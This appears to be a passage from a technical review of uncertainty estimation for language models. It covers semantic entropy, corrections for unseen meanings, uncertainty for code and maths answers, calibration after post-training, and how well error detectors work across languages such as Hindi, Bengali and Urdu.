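McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n samples contain k meanings, and f₁ of those meanings occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

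S = kn / (n − f₁)

In the Australian example, only "Melbourne" occurs once, so the estimate is 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3 meanings. The ratio C = k/S, here 0.9, estimates how much of the total probability belongs to meanings that have already appeared. The corrected entropy is

H = −Σ C p log(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ)

where p is the share of each group. Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability C p appears at all in n samples, so a rare meaning that did appear also stands in for others that did not. In the example, the correction raises the entropy from 1.30 to 1.53 bits.

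The estimate of S fails when all the answers differ, because n − f₁ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses the probabilities of entailment between answers instead of fixed groups. They take the larger of the two estimates, or use the second alone if all the answers differ.

They tested this hybrid with five models and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from 10 samples with semantic entropy from 100. The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The 100-sample value is also an estimate, and it will also be too low if there are many rare meanings.

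In the same study, the estimated number of meanings identified wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, even when semantic entropy used the model's probabilities. A more accurate entropy estimate is therefore not necessarily the best way to find wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues had already found that simply counting the groups worked fairly well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. Answers formed 3.89 groups on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

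### Partial similarity

Semantic entropy treats any two groups as completely different. "Apple" is as far from "Granny Smith" as it is from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a matrix K of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The entropy is then

KLE = −Σ λ log λ

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, which also add up to 1.

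With two answers whose similarity is s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit if the answers are unrelated (s = 0), 0.47 bits at s = 0.8, and zero if they mean the same thing (s = 1). Two slightly different dates would therefore count as mild uncertainty. Nikitin and colleagues derive the similarities from an entailment model's predictions and prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

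### Short and long answers

Short factual answers are the easiest to group, but grouping also has less to correct in them. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on twelve models that answer questions about images. The table gives the average AUROC by length of answer. Cost is relative to generating one answer. The models wrote the answers themselves at a temperature of 0.1.

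| Score | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, T = 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, T = 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token entropy did almost as well as kernel language entropy with less than a fifth of the computation, but only at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, almost every distribution is so sharp that its entropy is of little use for estimating uncertainty. Ten samples of a multiple-choice answer fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, which leaves little variation for semantic entropy to measure.

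For long answers, token entropy was barely better than chance, because most token choices concern wording or the order of points. For the largest models, with 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(True) worked best, reaching 0.76 on long answers compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

An AUROC of 0.76 still leaves many errors undetected. When kernel language entropy was used to choose which questions to answer, and at most 20% of the answers given could be wrong, the models could answer 51% of the short questions on average. Their accuracy on all the questions was 62%, so a perfect ranking of answers by uncertainty would have allowed them to answer about 78%.

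Whole passages are also hard to group. One biography may start with a person's family and another with their career, so neither entails the other even if every fact agrees. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score was the average semantic entropy over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this score had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was true. Seifi and colleagues did not split the long answers in their tests, so their figures don't show how much splitting them helps.

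### Mathematical answers

Software can compare the final results of many mathematical answers, so grouping them requires no entailment model. Two solutions that reach 42 by different routes belong in the same group. The usual score, self-consistency, is the share of samples in the largest group. It corresponds to the min-entropy of the groups rather than their Shannon entropy, which also depends on how the remaining answers are spread.

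Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. They compared it with stated confidence, a number the model gives with its answer, and with the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC on mathematics, averaged over GSM8K, AIME and the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

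| Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | – | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Both combined | – | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Combining both scores on two samples worked better than using either score alone on eight, so the two seem to catch different errors. With eight samples, self-consistency reached 0.90 on AIME but only 0.71 on GSM8K, although AIME had just 60 problems. The combined score was lower outside mathematics, at 0.82 for science and engineering and 0.77 for a group of subjects that included law and history.

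In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), self-consistency did better than stated confidence on mathematics and factual questions, but the paper tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which don't write long reasoning by default. Del and colleagues found that self-consistency was much weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. A model may already consider and reject several solutions in one long chain of reasoning, so another sample would add less information.

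### Programs

The similarity of two programs' text doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing. Renaming every variable changes much of the text but not how the program runs. Changing "age > 18" to "age >= 18" adds one character but changes the result for 18-year-olds.

Entailment models trained on ordinary language miss such differences. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that these models put most programs in a single group, so the entropy is close to zero whether or not the programs work. They instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input, then computed the entropy over the resulting groups. When they ran the programs to check, 93% to 97% of the pairs Gemini had labelled equivalent were equivalent.

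On 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, this functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for five models from OpenAI and Google, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for sequence probability. A score based on the single most uncertain token reached 0.77 to 0.80 and did better than average token entropy for all five models, probably because most tokens in a program are forced and dilute the average. Across Python, Java and SQL, a score based on functional groups was best in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language.

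Running the programs avoids relying on another model's judgment. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) has the model generate test inputs and groups programs whose outputs match on all of them, so no one needs to know the correct outputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs in a similar way, taking into account the type of error if a program crashes. It also measures how far apart the groups are. Tests cover only some inputs, so if none of them uses an age of 18, the two versions above end up in the same group. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific inputs.

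### Confident errors

Entropy depends only on how the answers are distributed, not on which one is right. A model that answers "Sydney" 95% of the time and "Canberra" 5% of the time has the same semantic entropy as one with the shares reversed. Ten samples from the first model would all be "Sydney" 60% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. More samples would give a better estimate of the entropy but would not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover models that are consistently wrong, for example because they learned a common misconception.

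This problem can be serious on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit such misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions and grouped them by the word pairs they shared. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603 on them, because a model can be unsure of individual tokens and still reach the same answer. That signal is weak, and over the whole set token entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

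A second model can help if it makes different mistakes, but models that have learned the same misconception will still agree with each other. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the variation within one model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.750 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and from 0.524 to 0.656 on GSM8K. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, however, the AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.753.

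### Whether post-training makes it worse

Instruction tuning narrows a model's next-token distributions, but that alone does not make its answers overconfident. The narrowing could affect only the wording, or it could favour correct answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are right as often as their samples suggest. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

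Calibration seems to depend on the type of training. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO). Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text discourages overconfidence. If a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict better by lowering that probability. This works only if the model can anticipate how likely each answer is before it starts writing.

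Rewards for correct answers create a different incentive. Suppose that, given the evidence, one answer has a 60% probability of being correct and another has 40%. A model that gives the answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but one that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours a model whose samples all agree, even though that model is wrong 40% of the time.

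Reasoning can have the opposite effect. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident, because the share of samples giving their most common answer was often much lower than the rate at which that answer was right, which was almost always. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems.

Liu measured how often all ten answers to a question fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned one. The rate was much lower for other tuned models, at 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Liu also tested one model family at each stage of training, and its rate rose from 0.0% to 1.5% with supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% with DPO. So the large effect comes from one model. Part of the difference could also reflect more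 uniform wording, because the answers were grouped by shared word pairs.

Repeated sampling can also be useful after post-training. Farquhar and colleagues got their average of 0.790 from models that were all tuned to follow instructions or to chat, and so were the models in Bouchard and colleagues' tests on code.

Rewording the question may reveal some uncertainty that repeating it does not. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrased questions than the base version. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead adds a training reward for agreement among a model's correct answers and disagreement among its incorrect ones, to make wrong answers easier to detect.

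### Questions with more than one right answer

High entropy isn't always a sign of error. Ten answers to "Name a country in Africa" could all differ and all be right. McCabe and colleagues make the same point, and they compiled 131 questions with many acceptable answers, up to 722 each.

The answers to some requests should vary. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, so a model that simulated one perfectly would look highly uncertain. Toney-Wails and Wails, whose coin-flip results appeared earlier, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten such tasks, first without and then with an explicit request for a fair or random choice. The table gives the entropy in bits for three of them.

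| Task | Ideal | GPT-4.1: plain | GPT-4.1: random | DeepSeek: plain | DeepSeek: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Pick a playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 | 3.49 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.59 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Every answer was valid, but the entropy was always too low, and asking for a random choice sometimes lowered it further. When asked to roll a die, both models answered 4 all ten times. The software reported average probabilities for DeepSeek's answer of 0.30 with the plain request and 0.59 with the explicit one. At those probabilities, ten fours in a row would happen less than once in 5,000 attempts, so the software may have sampled from a sharper distribution than the one it reported. If so, even the measured entropy overstates how much the answers vary.

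## Uncertainty estimates in different languages

High token entropy can mean that the model doesn't know a fact, but it can also come from the language of the answer. Suppose a service warns users when an answer's average token entropy is above a limit that its developers chose using English questions. In other languages, the service may warn users about correct answers or fail to warn them about wrong ones.

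### Four causes of high entropy

A model that never learned the county seat of Irion County, Texas, may name a different town each time it is asked. Token entropy and semantic entropy are then both high, as they should be. They are misleading only if the model keeps naming the same wrong town.

A model may also have learned the fact but handle the language poorly. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) shows two Bengali spellings of Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, that differ by a single mark. A model that splits its probability between them has high token entropy although both answers are right. Semantic entropy is also too high if the software puts the two spellings in different groups. Misreading the question can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found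 that models did worse when the same content was in a lower-resource language (one with less text to train on) than in English, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Some languages allow more wordings of the same answer than others. If the words of a Lithuanian answer can go in four equally likely orders, this adds 2 bits to the entropy of the text and divides the probability of each sequence by four. Semantic entropy stays the same if the method correctly groups the four versions as one meaning.

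The way a tokenizer splits words can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model is choosing among four equally likely cities and is certain of everything else in its answer. If the answer takes 4 tokens in English and 16 in Bengali, the average token entropy is 0.5 bits in English and 0.125 in Bengali, and the length-normalized probabilities are 0.71 and 0.92. An entropy threshold of 0.3 bits would therefore flag only the English answer, though the model is equally unsure in both. The entropy of the city name's first token can be even more misleading. All Bengali letters begin with the same byte in UTF-8, so if the tokenizer splits them into bytes, the first token is the same for every city and its entropy is zero.

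### Detecting wrong answers in five languages

Datta and colleagues tested how well software detects wrong answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion). Three of the five tasks asked for capitals, countries and official languages, with about 2,500 questions per task. The other two used multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, but these questions were not available in Urdu.

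They compared three kinds of detector:

- a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations or attention scores at the first token of the answer, after training on answers labelled right or wrong
- SelfCheckGPT, which measures how well an answer's wording matches 20 other sampled answers
- semantic entropy, also with 20 samples.

The table shows the results for capitals. Accuracy and AUROC are averaged over all four models, and the entropies over the three smaller ones. The internal detector is the one that reads activations. The base of the logarithm is not stated.

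| Language | Accuracy | First-token entropy | Entropy of internal detector | AUROC: internal | AUROC: SelfCheckGPT | AUROC: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| German | 64% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 32% | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Bengali | 28% | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Urdu | 26% | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

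Datta and colleagues conclude that detection declines much less than accuracy. From English to Urdu, accuracy on capitals fell by 66%, while the AUROC of semantic entropy fell by only 17%. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and semantic entropy's margin above chance fell from 0.21 to 0.09, a loss of 57%. The same calculation gives a loss of 31% for the internal detector. On this task, the conclusion therefore holds for the internal detector but hardly for semantic entropy.

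Other tasks gave different results. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 in English and 0.69 in Urdu, although accuracy fell from 81% to 38%. On science questions in Bengali, accuracy and the AUROC of semantic entropy were both about half as far above chance as in English.

Using a single limit on first-token entropy for every language is risky. This entropy was usually higher in the lower-resource languages, which Datta and colleagues attribute to less familiar tokens, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception. On questions about countries, its entropy was 0.49 in English and 0.35 in Hindi, while its accuracy was 77% and 37%. On questions about official languages, its entropy was 0.74 and 0.36, and its accuracy was 70% and 44%. A single limit would probably have flagged more of its answers in English, where it was more often right.

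The detector's own entropy varied much less, partly because a choice between two outcomes has at most 0.69 nats of entropy. Low detector entropy doesn't mean the detector is accurate. It was 0.07 nats for the smaller Mistral model on Hindi questions about countries, but the model got only 7% of these questions right, so a detector could have low entropy by giving every answer a high probability of being wrong.

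Detectors trained only on English answers worked poorly in other languages. On questions about capitals, the detector that uses attention scores had an AUROC in Urdu of 0.52 after training on English, 0.70 after training on Urdu, and 0.67 after training on all five languages together. Datta and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical internal signal that is near −5 for wrong answers and 5 for correct ones in English, but near 10 for wrong answers and −10 for correct ones in Urdu. The signal easily separates right from wrong answers within either language, but a rule learned from English would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

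Some of the differences may come from errors in the labels. An answer to a factual question was labeled correct only if it contained the reference answer. In manual checks outside English, people agreed with these labels on 78% to 96% of answers, depending on the language and task. Most of the errors were correct answers labeled wrong, mainly because of variant spellings.

### Grouping answers outside English

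The entailment model that groups answers for semantic entropy may be trained only on English. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses such a model, deberta-large-mnli. If the model can't process answers in another language, it may put every wording in its own group. Suppose ten Hindi answers all name the right city, in five equally common wordings. Semantic entropy should be zero, but with five groups it is 2.32 bits. That is higher than the 2 bits for a model that answers in English and picks evenly among four cities. The entailment model could also make the opposite mistake and put all the answers in one group, as entailment models did with programs.

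Datta and colleagues instead used LaBSE, a multilingual model that turns each answer into a list of numbers. They grouped answers whose similarity was above 0.75, a threshold they chose with the help of native speakers. This avoids an English-only model, but sentences that differ only in the name of a city may still look very similar. Increasing the number of sampled answers from 10 to 20 barely changed AUROC.

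Kuhn and colleagues checked these groups by hand for 300 English answers, but nobody appears to have done so in other languages. The closest evidence is *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (2025), which tested entailment between documents in different languages. Translating everything into English raised the F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 59.9 to 67.3 and that of DocNLI, a specialised model, from 64.5 to 68.7. Two short answers in the same language should be easier to compare than documents in different languages, so translation could help semantic entropy less.

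Translating sampled answers into English before grouping them makes it possible to use an English entailment model and can merge variant spellings. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method to measure whether models give the same facts in different languages. It samples ten answers per question at each of two temperatures, converts them to standard English names and compares how often each name occurs.

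Translation can also introduce errors. When Datta and colleagues tried out translation systems, some turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". If a translator does this to only some of the answers, answers with the same meaning end up in different groups. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) checks each answer against a reference in the same language rather than comparing answers across languages, where a model's judgments may be less reliable.

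Translating the question into English changes what the score measures, because the model then answers in English. Its uncertainty in English may be low even if it would be very unsure in Urdu. Translation errors can also change the right answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a mathematics problem in which human translators had turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday".

### Choosing a language by its entropy

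If entropy were comparable across languages, a system could answer each question in whichever language gave the lowest entropy. *1+1>2* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this with Llama 2 7B. It trained classifiers to pick the best language using the entropy and perplexity of the question and the answer in each language. Their accuracy was at most 60%, which the paper describes as no better than random guessing.

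They blame the model's overconfidence in wrong answers. A constant difference between languages, such as one from tokenization, can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier could learn to correct for it. The question's topic was more informative. Given only the question, small classifiers could predict whether it concerned knowledge that is scarce in its language, with 87% accuracy for Chinese and 95% for English.

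Low entropy may also reflect a preference for English. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that when models had to cite the correct source document, their next-token distribution had lower entropy if that document was in English.

Later systems do better by letting the model choose a language based on the content of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) tested this on facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, asking about each fact in the other languages. The model first considered where the fact came from, then picked a language to reason in. This raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over answering directly, compared with 9 points for always reasoning in English and 6 for reasoning in the language of the question. Accuracy reached 53.1%, slightly higher than the 51.0% when the model was told to use the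 language of the article.

No fixed choice of language works best for every model. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) tested reading comprehension in Urdu and Yoruba. Putting the text into English raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B from 46% to 85%, but left Llama 3.1 8B at about 44%. They also examined the models' predictions at each layer. In the Llama model, confidence matched accuracy best around layers 10 to 17, but entropy kept falling until about layers 22 to 26, so lower entropy did not make the confidence more reliable. Their method therefore uses calibration error instead of entropy to decide when to add an English version of the question.

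*No One Fits All* (2026) instead trains a router to choose between answering directly and translating first. The router's inputs include the number of names and rare words in each answer and how well the answer fits the question.

### Calibration and ranking by language

AUROC doesn't measure whether the confidence values themselves are accurate, so researchers also report calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

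In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. They defined confidence as the probability of the chosen option. The table shows some results for Llama 3, whose later training was mainly in English, and Aya, a model designed for many languages.

| Language | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: calibration error | Llama 3: AUROC | Aya: accuracy | Aya: calibration error | Aya: AUROC |
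|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 5% | 0.80 | 57% | 21% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 52% | 18% | 0.72 | 51% | 28% | 0.71 |
| German | 44% | 26% | 0.65 | 53% | 27% | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 40% | 28% | 0.62 | 42% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 32% | 24% | 0.61 | 31% | 32% | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 27% | 8% | 0.58 | 26% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 23% | 42% | 0.51 | 52% | 17% | 0.67 |

Llama 3 seems well calibrated in Yoruba, but its confidence is of little use there. On questions with four options, random guessing with 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3's Chinese result is suspicious because its accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing. An error in extracting the model's answers could explain this better than a general weakness in Chinese.

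For all eight model families in the study, average AUROC was 6 to 16 percentage points lower outside English. Qwen3's calibration error was similar in English and other languages, at 12% and 14%, but its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Similar calibration across languages therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's uncertainty estimates identify its errors equally well.

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) compares several confidence scores on open-ended questions in six languages. The table shows AUROC, then calibration error, for short answers by Qwen3 8B. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and was trained only on French examples.

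| Score | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.81 (61%) | 0.79 (62%) | 0.81 (56%) |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 (59%) | 0.72 (61%) | 0.67 (72%) |
| P(True) | 0.30 (19%) | 0.43 (12%) | 0.60 (13%) |
| Probe trained on French | 0.82 (20%) | 0.80 (16%) | 0.64 (16%) |

Length-normalized probability ranked answers about equally well in all three languages, although its values were far too high. P(True) had the lowest calibration error, but its AUROC in Spanish and Russian was worse than chance. The model answered only 12% to 18% of these questions correctly, and P(True)'s calibration errors were almost equal to these accuracies. P(True) was probably close to zero for nearly every answer, which is roughly calibrated when most answers are wrong.

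Kyriakou and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC was generally lower in languages less similar to the one it was trained on. Its calibration depended more on whether the model's accuracy was similar in the two languages.

### Separate thresholds and normalization

As with watermarks, a separate threshold for each language corrects for scores that are generally higher or lower there, but it can't improve AUROC.

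The results for capitals show that a threshold helps little when the signal is weak. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, the average accuracy and semantic-entropy AUROC in the table imply that keeping only the most certain tenth of the answers would raise accuracy from 77% to about 94% in English, but from 26% to only about 38% in Urdu. No useful threshold would make the accepted Urdu answers as reliable as the English ones.

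Correcting confidence values separately for each language seems to work better than using one correction for all. Zhou and colleagues first adjusted each model with a single temperature for all languages. This lowered Aya's calibration error from 24% to 15%, because Aya was overconfident in every language, but raised Llama 3's from 22% to 23%. A method that chose layers and fitted a correction for each language lowered both errors to about 3%. AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Llama 3 but fell from 0.68 to 0.67 for Aya. Since the method also changed which layers supplied the confidence, these results don't show how much the separate corrections would help on their own.

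Such corrections need labelled answers in each language. Mitra and Agrawal used only 20 examples for each group of languages with similar resources, so one answer changes a group's measured accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Normalizing entropy without labels is easier but can hide real differences:

- **Dividing by the number of tokens** makes the same uncertainty look smaller in languages with longer token sequences, as in the Bengali example.
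- **Dividing by the highest possible entropy** changes nothing in a comparison within one model, because the vocabulary is the same for every language.
- **Subtracting each language's average entropy** removes constant differences, but also treats an average Urdu answer as being as safe as an average English one, even if the model is wrong three times as often in Urdu.

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on token counts if it is calculated from the share of answers in each group, but it still depends on correct grouping. No study appears to have compared these normalizations on the same answers in several languages.

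### Languages without evidence

Datta and colleagues report semantic entropy results in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but comparable tests seem to be missing for Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Turkish and all African languages. Zhou and colleagues tested reading comprehension in 122 languages and varieties, including many with few resources, but their questions were multiple-choice, which avoids the problems of varied wording and grouping answers.

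Open-ended tests cover far fewer languages. Kyriakou and colleagues used English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, partly because few sets of open-ended questions have parallel translations. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained classifiers to find false statements in 30 European languages and reported how often models made such statements in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The rates were highest for the smallest model in Icelandic, with errors in up to 60% of answers, but they don't show whether high entropy would have revealed the errors.
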